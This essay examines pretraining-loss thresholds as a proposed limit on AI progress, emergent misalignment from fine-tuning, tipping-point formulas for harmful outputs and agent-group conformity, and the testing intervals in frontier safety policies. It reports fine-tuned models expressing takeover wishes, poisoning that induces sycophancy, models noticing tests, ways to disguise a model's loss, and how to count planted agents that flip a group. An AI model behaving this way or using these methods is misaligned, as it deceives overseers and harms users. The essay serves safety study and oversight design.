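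This evidence comes mostly from comparisons in which the researchers controlled the data and tested models straight after pretraining. The thresholds also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Code, for example, is often more predictable than prose, so the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found isn't comparable to the much lower losses that OpenAI reports on its own code.

### Pachocki's proposal

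On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, which is a standard result of information theory. An ideal code needs −log₂(p) bits to store a token that the model gave probability p, so better predictions allow the same text to be stored in fewer bits. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, losses of 0.91 and 0.70 correspond to 1.31 and 1.01 bits per token, respectively.

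Pachocki pairs new abilities with losses of about 0.99, 0.91, just under 0.8 and 0.76. On the same assumption about units, the geometric mean probability that the models gave the right token was about 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 and 47 per cent at 0.76.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), extrapolates from recent progress and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. The typical probability would pass one half in this range, though no theory gives that value special importance. He admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in this range, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

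He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response to the graph, that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". The lack of predictions is a serious weakness in the thresholds. Loss has fallen over the same years that new abilities have arrived, so anyone could match the two afterwards, even if loss had little to do with the abilities. A better test would be to predict the loss at which an ability will appear, or to show that models from several developers gained an ability at the same loss on the same text.

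### When models might reach the window

The date of the next threshold is easier to estimate than its effects. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

To get from 0.76 to the upper edge of the window at 0.70, the loss has to fall by 0.06. The time this takes is

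0.06/0.022 ≈ 2.7 years at the old rate, or

0.06/0.156 ≈ 0.38 years at the new one, which is under five months.

Reaching the lower edge at 0.68 would take about 3.6 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, or six months at the recent rate. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the recent rate continues, and that rate is itself uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. At four to ten times the old rate, a fall of 0.06 would take about three to eight months.

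The line is also fitted to release dates and leaves out OpenAI's most advanced internal model, so an outsider who extends it is estimating when the public will get a model with a given loss. OpenAI will have that model earlier and may already be using it for research.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power it previously could not exploit.

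A catch-up like this can easily look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose research would normally lower the loss at a steady rate, but a developer applies none of it for two years, then applies all of it within six months, along with the new research from those months. The loss falls at five times the normal rate during those six months and then returns to the normal rate. Anyone who extrapolated from the six months will expect the next threshold far too soon.

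Anthropic's figures somewhat support this explanation. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. However, if the acceleration were only OpenAI catching up, there would be no reason to see it at Anthropic. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested instead that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, meaning text kept out of training for use in tests.

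The loss cannot keep falling in a straight line for long. At 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every token with certainty. Code contains choices that nobody could predict from the preceding text, so the loss has a floor above zero. Pachocki lists not knowing where that floor is among the difficulties of his proposal. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 17 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.4, but 38 per cent if it is 0.6, which would probably be much harder to achieve.

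### Compared with a computed critical point

Kramers and Wannier derived the critical temperature of the square Ising grid from the rule for how its spins interact. They also knew that the order parameter, magnetisation, would change there. Pachocki has no comparable rule. He expects something important to happen at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 because important things happened at higher losses, but he cannot say which quantity will change.

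His position is closer to that of the first physicists to reach very low temperatures. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who had learned to liquefy helium three years earlier, cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. He could plan when his apparatus would reach that temperature, but he had no theory that predicted superconductivity, and he discovered it because he happened to be measuring resistance.

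Physicists were slower to notice a second transition in the same range, when liquid helium cooled below about 2.2 kelvin becomes a superfluid and flows without friction. Onnes's laboratory was cooling helium past that point by 1911, but physicists did not recognise superfluidity until about 1938, when they measured how the liquid flowed through very narrow gaps. AI developers could similarly reach a loss of 0.70 on schedule and not notice a new ability for some time because none of their tests involved it.

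The loss cannot show them what they have missed, because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose that a dangerous skill matters for one token in 100,000, and that learning it raises the probability of those tokens from one in a thousand to one in two. The loss falls by

ln(500)/100,000 ≈ 0.00006.

At the 2026 rate, the loss falls by that much in about three and a half hours. A developer could watch the curve closely and see no sign of the change.

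### Different abilities at the same loss

A more direct objection is that models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raised it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve. But he points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This stage teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

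Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

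The first three losses are all between about 0.902 and 0.904. Much of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. His figures suggest that loss matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reinforcement learning used to make later reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher with a loss about 0.027 lower. If that ratio held, a further fall of 0.06 would add about 22 points, as much as o3 gained over GPT-4o. This is a rough estimate because the ratio comes from only two models.

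Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Anyone relying on a loss threshold would have missed the arrival of AI that reasons at length before answering.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss fell suddenly but, Techkoll reports, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can improve on tests while its loss barely changes. They hypothesize that OpenAI's models have combined lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions over time, which could explain why only the loss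 curve bends.

In Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, there is an estimate of how much progress would continue if the loss stopped falling. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted an equation of the form

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date.

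The coefficient c, the improvement per year among models with the same loss, was 6.9 ECI points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued without a fall in loss. If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress.

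Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate would hold under a cap. Companies would put more effort into later training, which could make progress faster than he estimates, or they might exhaust what later training can add to a fixed base model. His sample also leaves out the first move from ordinary models to reasoning models. OpenAI made that move in under a year, between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, and gained 22 points. If the two versions of the index have similar scales, that gain is about three times Ivanov's yearly figure.

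Ivanov's study does weaken another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI measured loss on code while its newer models trained on more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and got nearly the same result each time.

### Measuring loss across companies

A loss limit shared by all developers needs a different measure from the usual loss per token, because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose a model's losses on every token of a document add up to 900. If its tokeniser splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. An equally good predictor whose tokeniser splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 per token and appears to be inside Pachocki's window.

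Developers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim still objects that other companies should not have to argue for an adjustment that makes the rule fair.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and usually splits a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the figures would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. However, the change of tokeniser could not explain the flat stretch after GPT-4o or the fall in 2026.

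A developer could also make the loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model which never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter. A more discreet method would be to have the model give one token in a thousand a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. This would raise its average loss by about 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.66 look like one at 0.76. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude versions by inspecting the training data and code, and perhaps by retraining the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. It would be harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for a plausible technical reason.

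### What a limit on loss would control

Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favour a limit on loss but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. Their main worry is an overhang, in which researchers keep finding better training methods during the limit and the company uses them all at once when it ends. A year of this research at the 2026 pace would allow a fall of about 0.156 in loss, slightly more than the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, and a company might achieve it in a single training run. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

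A limit meant to prevent surprises could therefore lead to a bigger surprise later. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would probably be worthwhile because it would give more time for safety work, and developers could lift the limit gradually. They also suggest limiting research on pretraining methods. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the limit.

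Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what pretraining loss leaves out. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

Loss has an advantage over training compute, the measure governments and companies have often used to set limits. Faisal reports that developers trained most Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed, because better methods had reduced the compute needed. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would catch any of those improvements that made the base model a better predictor.

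Loss is therefore a useful but insufficient control parameter. It predicts abilities well only if the later training is fixed, just as temperature determines whether pure water is a liquid or a gas only if the pressure is fixed. Du and colleagues came close to meeting that condition by testing models straight after pretraining, but commercial developers change the later training all the time. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from such a change, which loss would not reveal.

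## Tipping points into misaligned behaviour

Later training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, usually to improve it at one job. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a wish to take over the world or a willingness to kill people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

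"Emergent" here means that the broad misbehaviour was unplanned, unexpected and absent from the training examples, not that it appeared suddenly. The main experiment compared finished models, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code, so the result would have been the same if the misbehaviour had developed gradually during fine-tuning.

The measured rate of emergent misalignment varies with the study and the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate was about 20 per cent on eight questions chosen afterwards as interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect is well replicated. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports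 rates of 27 per cent after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 35 per cent for bad financial advice and 27 per cent for bad sports advice.

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, only the two with 235 and 671 billion parameters became consistently misaligned. They suggest that a model may need about 200 billion parameters before the effect is reliable. But in a second experiment, fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, so any size threshold depends on the training data, as thresholds for abilities do.

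### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Two studies from 2025 claim a sudden change. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on several kinds of bad advice. In the simplest case, they froze the model, trained only a tiny add-on that pushes the model's internal activity in a single direction, and tracked that direction through training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the add-on learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and a transition also appeared in how misalignment responded to scaling the add-on's effect. On this measure, the internal and behavioural changes coincided. However, users only encounter the model with the add-on at normal strength, so they might not see a jump.

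In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch estimated how far a model's answers shifted overall across successive stages of fine-tuning, and how much of the shift came from particular traits, such as alignment or verbosity, which served as order parameters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total shift and was the last trait to get worse, after style and persona had changed. A transition detected in the answers as a whole would therefore mostly reflect a change of style.

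Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the parameters at each step. Because this internal change came first, developers could use the peak as an early warning.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and reproduced the misalignment, but not the transition. They saw no clear peak in the gradient norm except one near step 200, which they considered spurious. The add-on's direction also turned sharply near step 200, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers. That comparison is flawed because the turn comes from a run with a tiny add-on and the misalignment scores come from a run with a larger one. Their result is a reason to be cautious about the transition, but it does not refute it.

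Rao and colleagues also alternated bad and good advice to test for hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. Hysteresis is typical of first-order transitions. They seemed to find it at first, because forty good examples realigned the model and it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

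Frequent testing gives a better idea of how fast the change happens. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model after every two steps of training on bad medical data. The model began giving malicious answers at steps 14 to 16, about 3 to 4 per cent of the way through training. By step 20, the average score for malice had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data. With tests only every 50 steps, this rise would have looked like a jump.

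The same model began to make up facts at step 2, and Park and colleagues propose this behaviour as an early warning of malice. They put the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, but the gap between the onset of made-up facts and the onset of malice is only 12 to 14 steps, or six or seven checkpoints. The warning can also be a false alarm, as it was on bad mathematical data, where made-up facts rose steeply while malice stayed close to zero.

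Schreiber and Goldstein tested less often, about eight times in a run of some 40 steps. In one run, their largest model showed almost no misalignment up to step 8, by which time it had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. Misalignment then rose quickly. Stopping early kept at least 90 per cent of the skill and avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs. It never worked this well with bad medical advice, where the misalignment came earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on one task and found no strong case of better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. But they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would later behave on particular questions.

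These studies mostly follow behaviour over training steps, but the number of bad examples is a more natural control parameter. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, jumped at around 250 poisoned examples and then stayed fairly level. However, the number of examples alone cannot determine a threshold. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5 per cent of the bad data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while another selection of the same size led to only 20 per cent.

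### A formula for when an answer turns bad

A model's answer can also turn from good to bad partway through, without any further training. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), by the George Washington University physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, gives a formula for when this happens. The formula comes closest in this debate to a computed critical point for harm.

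The argument starts from a single attention head. Suppose the prompt is a single neutral word P, and the model can answer with a good word G or a bad word B. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors, such as P·G, is larger when the arrows are longer and point in more similar directions. At each step, the head averages all the words so far, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest word. It then produces whichever of G or B has the larger dot product with this average.

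After n good words, the average is proportional to

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G.

The bad word wins once its dot product with this average exceeds the good word's. Setting the two equal gives the tipping point:

n* = [e^(P·G) × P·(G − B)] / [e^(G·G) × G·(B − G)],

rounded up to a whole number. For a longer prompt, the top becomes a sum over its words, and any good words already in the prompt bring the tipping point forward.

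The numerator is positive if the prompt favours a good answer. The denominator is positive if G·B is greater than G·G, meaning that the good word matches the bad word better than it matches itself. This is possible only if the bad word's vector, B, is longer than the good word's, G. Each good word then pulls the average towards G, which makes B slightly more likely to be chosen. If G·B is less than G·G, an answer that starts with good words never tips into bad ones.

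*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives an example with P = (0.383, −0.321), G = (0.820, 0) and B = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are P·G = 0.314, P·B = 0.171, G·G = 0.672 and G·B = 0.710. The formula gives 2.6, so the head produces three good words and then only bad ones. With these vectors, the answer tips once the prompt's share of the average is below about 21 per cent. That share falls to 41 per cent after one good word, 26 per cent after two and 19 per cent after three.

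The average moves smoothly, but the output jumps because the head always picks the top-scoring word, much as a multiple-choice score jumps when the right option narrowly overtakes the wrong one. If the model picks words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, the change is more gradual. The tipping point n* is a time, not the value of a control parameter. The condition G·B = G·G is more like a critical point, because it separates answers that eventually tip from answers that never do, and n* grows without limit as the two sides approach equality.

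The derivation leaves out word order, the learned transformations that a real head applies to its vectors, and all the other heads and layers. The formula is exact within this model, so its agreement with a simulation of the same head provides no evidence about chatbots. George Washington University's *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025) announced that the formula could "pinpoint the moment" of tipping, which at that stage was true only of the simplified head.

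### Tests on real models

To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo replace the single words with typical good and bad statements, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance which bad content to look for. Johnson and Huo average the model's internal activity over six statements of each kind, late in the network; vectors from the first layer give wrong predictions.

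Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In 16 of 18 cases, it correctly predicted whether bad content came immediately or after a delay. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A forecaster with that success rate, 72 per cent, would get at least 16 right about 9 per cent of the time by luck, so the formula's advantage is not well established. The method also has trouble with negation, because "The Earth is not flat" is close to "The Earth is flat" in the model's internal activity.

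*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a 12-billion-parameter model, which brought the score to 19 out of 21. The test still used only three questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people. The forecast also used the first token of the model's answer, which makes it easier to tell whether the answer starts badly. Johnson and Huo compare their score with a coin toss, which is too weak a baseline when most answers turn bad immediately.

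An artificial test of the formula's exact timing consisted of 50 runs, each putting the example vectors through a complete transformer layer with ten attention heads and partly random parameters. The formula predicted tipping at step 4, and 40 of the 50 runs tipped at step 5. This is encouraging but far from a test of a real chatbot, which has dozens of layers with trained parameters.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) acknowledges the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version and extends the theory to any number of layers. The answer still tips when the prompt's share falls to a critical value, but each layer adds some of the prompt back, so it tips later. This version still ignores word order and the learned transformations, and its main test is the same one, with a result of 19 out of 21.

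Nobody has checked the predicted tipping point on a leading commercial model. The companies that run these models could do so, but outsiders cannot see the internal vectors the formula needs. Johnson and Huo therefore rely on qualitative similarities for these models. For example, they cite a study in which 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts were harmful. Harmful answers are common under those conditions, but many other theories would predict that too.

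Johnson and Huo also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Bad replies were more likely when more of the earlier conversation had been bad, but the length of the earlier conversation made no clear difference. They present this as confirming a prediction they published in April 2025, although the main text of that paper discusses single answers, not long conversations. The analysis used message labels rather than the models' internal vectors, so it cannot test the formula directly.

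### Groups of models

A computed tipping point has better support in groups of AI agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed a language model the opinions of the other agents in a group, usually 49 of them, and asked it to choose between two positions. They repeated this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Let m be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

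½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures conformity and h the model's own bias. A settled group therefore satisfies m = tanh(β(m + h)), which is the mean-field equation for a magnet with an outside field added. Mean-field theory suits these agents much better than it suits the Ising grid, because each agent sees the whole group.

If β is 2, the theory predicts that a group can stay stuck on the opinion it would not normally choose as long as the absolute value of h is below about 0.27. At h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favoured opinion 69 per cent of the time. When nine in ten of the others hold the other opinion, this falls to about 8 per cent, so the majority sustains itself.

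De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed their minds. On one question about gender, 35 of these stubborn agents flipped a group of 50, and the group stayed flipped after the stubborn agents had gone. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers measured β and h from individual choices and used them to predict how many stubborn agents would tip each group. The observed tipping points clustered around these predictions. This method is much closer to how physicists predict a transition than anything in the work on fine-tuning.

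However, "misaligned" in this study means only that a group has settled on the opposite of its usual preference. The opinion pairs include cats versus dogs, so the theory predicts when a group will switch opinions, not whether the switch would be harmful. Where it would be harmful, an attacker could use the same calculation to work out how many agents to plant. In some cases, this was fewer than one for every ten in the group.

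## Testing schedules that must catch a sudden jump

The developer of a new frontier model usually cannot calculate when a dangerous ability will appear, so it has to test often enough to find the ability before it does harm. How often it needs to test depends on how fast abilities can arise, so the testing interval in a company's safety policy reflects a belief about sudden jumps.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential early statement of this belief, which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem". They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected during development and after release. Part of their evidence was graphs by Wei and colleagues in which particular skills jump while overall performance improves smoothly, though they acknowledged that critics disputed this. The rest of their argument doesn't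 depend on jumps. A general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test for them all, and users keep discovering new ones.

If developers discover a dangerous capability only after releasing a model, the release can be impossible to undo. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to cover development as well as release. They also suggested that developers of more dangerous models might have to avoid large jumps in capability between generations.

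### Fourfold steps and a sixfold margin

Two months later, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels, and put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures meant to contain it, so it needed warning before a model reached level 3.

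The policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the compute. The tests checked for warning signs that were meant to appear well before the dangerous abilities. Anthropic aimed for the dangerous abilities to require about six times as much effective compute as the warning signs.

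The margin has to be larger than the step. Suppose that the warning sign appears at compute C and the danger at mC, and that tests come each time compute grows by a factor s. If one test falls just before C, the next comes at almost sC, which leaves a factor of

m/s

before the danger. With m = 6 and s = 4, this is 1.5. If m were less than s, the danger could arrive before the warning.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had run its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin because, it said, "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might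 need quantitative predictions later.

Setting a margin of six means forecasting the distance between two abilities, which nobody can do if dangerous abilities really appear unpredictably. The belief that they do is the reason for testing often, but it also undermines the margin that is supposed to make the testing safe.

OpenAI (2023) chose a smaller step in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled and after major algorithmic breakthroughs.

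### The rules in late 2026

Testing schedules have since largely replaced compute steps with calendar intervals, model releases and judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy's timing rules contain no compute step. They set deadlines for publication, so Anthropic may test far more often than they imply, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy how often.

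Anthropic's promise to pause has also become conditional, which limits the use of catching a jump in time, because the company may not have to act on the result. Anthropic now commits to delaying development if it has both a model capable of automating its research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It reasons that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

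The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing mainly when a planned deployment could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. A model with a "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

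A real case soon arose under the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of tests on Astra, then an upcoming model, had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical ability. The tests therefore revealed this possibility before public release. But a Critical ability calls for safeguards as soon as the model has it, and Astra already existed when OpenAI reached its conclusion.

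The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers providers of models that pose systemic risk, and makes evaluations part of a model's entire life cycle. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers run lighter tests at trigger points during development, complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and monitor it afterwards. They choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or the stage of development. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for such things as later improvements to the model and tests that failed to bring out everything it can do. The code sets no number for the interval between trigger points or for the margin. Companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu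 gives August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement.

### How many tests fall inside a rise

Whether a schedule can catch a jump is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model's success rate on a dangerous task rises from 5 to 95 per cent while effective compute grows by a factor w. On a logarithmic scale, the rise has length log w and the tests are log s apart. The average number of tests inside the rise is therefore

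log w / log s.

With fourfold steps between tests, a rise with w = 16 contains two tests and one with w = 4 contains one. A rise with w = 2 contains half a test on average, so there is an even chance that no test falls within it. If none does, the developer would see a model that almost always fails, followed by one that almost always succeeds.

The calculation does not depend on whether the change is a phase transition. A smooth rise with w = 2 and a discontinuity look identical if no test falls within the rise. Testing more often will never produce an intermediate score for a discontinuity, but it does limit how far past the jump a model can get before somebody notices.

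GPT-3's addition scores give an idea of realistic widths. They rose from 8 to 80 per cent as the model grew about thirteenfold, and compute grew by about the same factor because OpenAI trained both sizes on the same amount of text. Fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve through the two scores gives w ≈ 55, and the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues gives about 78. Either way, about three tests spaced fourfold apart would have fallen inside one of the field's most famous jumps, unless the true curve was much steeper somewhere between the two models. Induction heads, however, formed while the amount of training only doubled, so tests at fourfold intervals could easily have missed the change.

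A test during the rise may still come too late to give warning, because performance may already be at 90 per cent. On a logistic curve, the stretch from 5 to 20 per cent is only about 26 per cent of the rise. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute guarantees a reading in that stretch only if w is at least about 190. For twofold increases, the threshold is only about 14, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's original step.

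Logarithmic steps are also very uneven in time. In a 100-day training run at constant speed, a developer who tests on day 25 will not reach the next fourfold step until day 100. Twofold steps would add a test on day 50, but that would still leave a 50-day gap before the final test.

A calendar has the opposite weakness, because effective compute grows more between tests when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress by starting from a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If tests are six months apart, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 between them at the ordinary rate and 9 at the doubled rate. A rise with w = 4 would always contain at least one test at the ordinary rate, but at the doubled rate it would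 contain none about 37 per cent of the time. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this a practical concern, although the policy's figures are only an illustration.

### Gains that the schedule does not count

A model can improve after its last scheduled test. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the available tools. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to software can all make a model more capable, and most cost little compared with training. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this by placing a model in level 3 if it could reach that level with additional techniques costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost. But testers can only try techniques they know about. If later techniques help as much as multiplying the training compute by g, the margin m has to exceed s × g. With a margin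 of six and fourfold steps, any g above 1.5 could use up the margin.

Better training algorithms cause a similar problem if a rule counts only physical compute. In the policy's example, physical compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve fourfold in about 15 months, so a fourfold step in physical compute is a sixteenfold step in effective compute. Counting effective compute solves this in principle, but somebody has to estimate it, and estimates based on pretraining loss would have missed the gains behind o3.

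Broad capability scores can also fail to reflect a large change in the ability that matters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal Anthropic model called Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3. Two more gains of that size would take it past 85 per cent, the level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff. A schedule based on the general index might not have triggered a new test.

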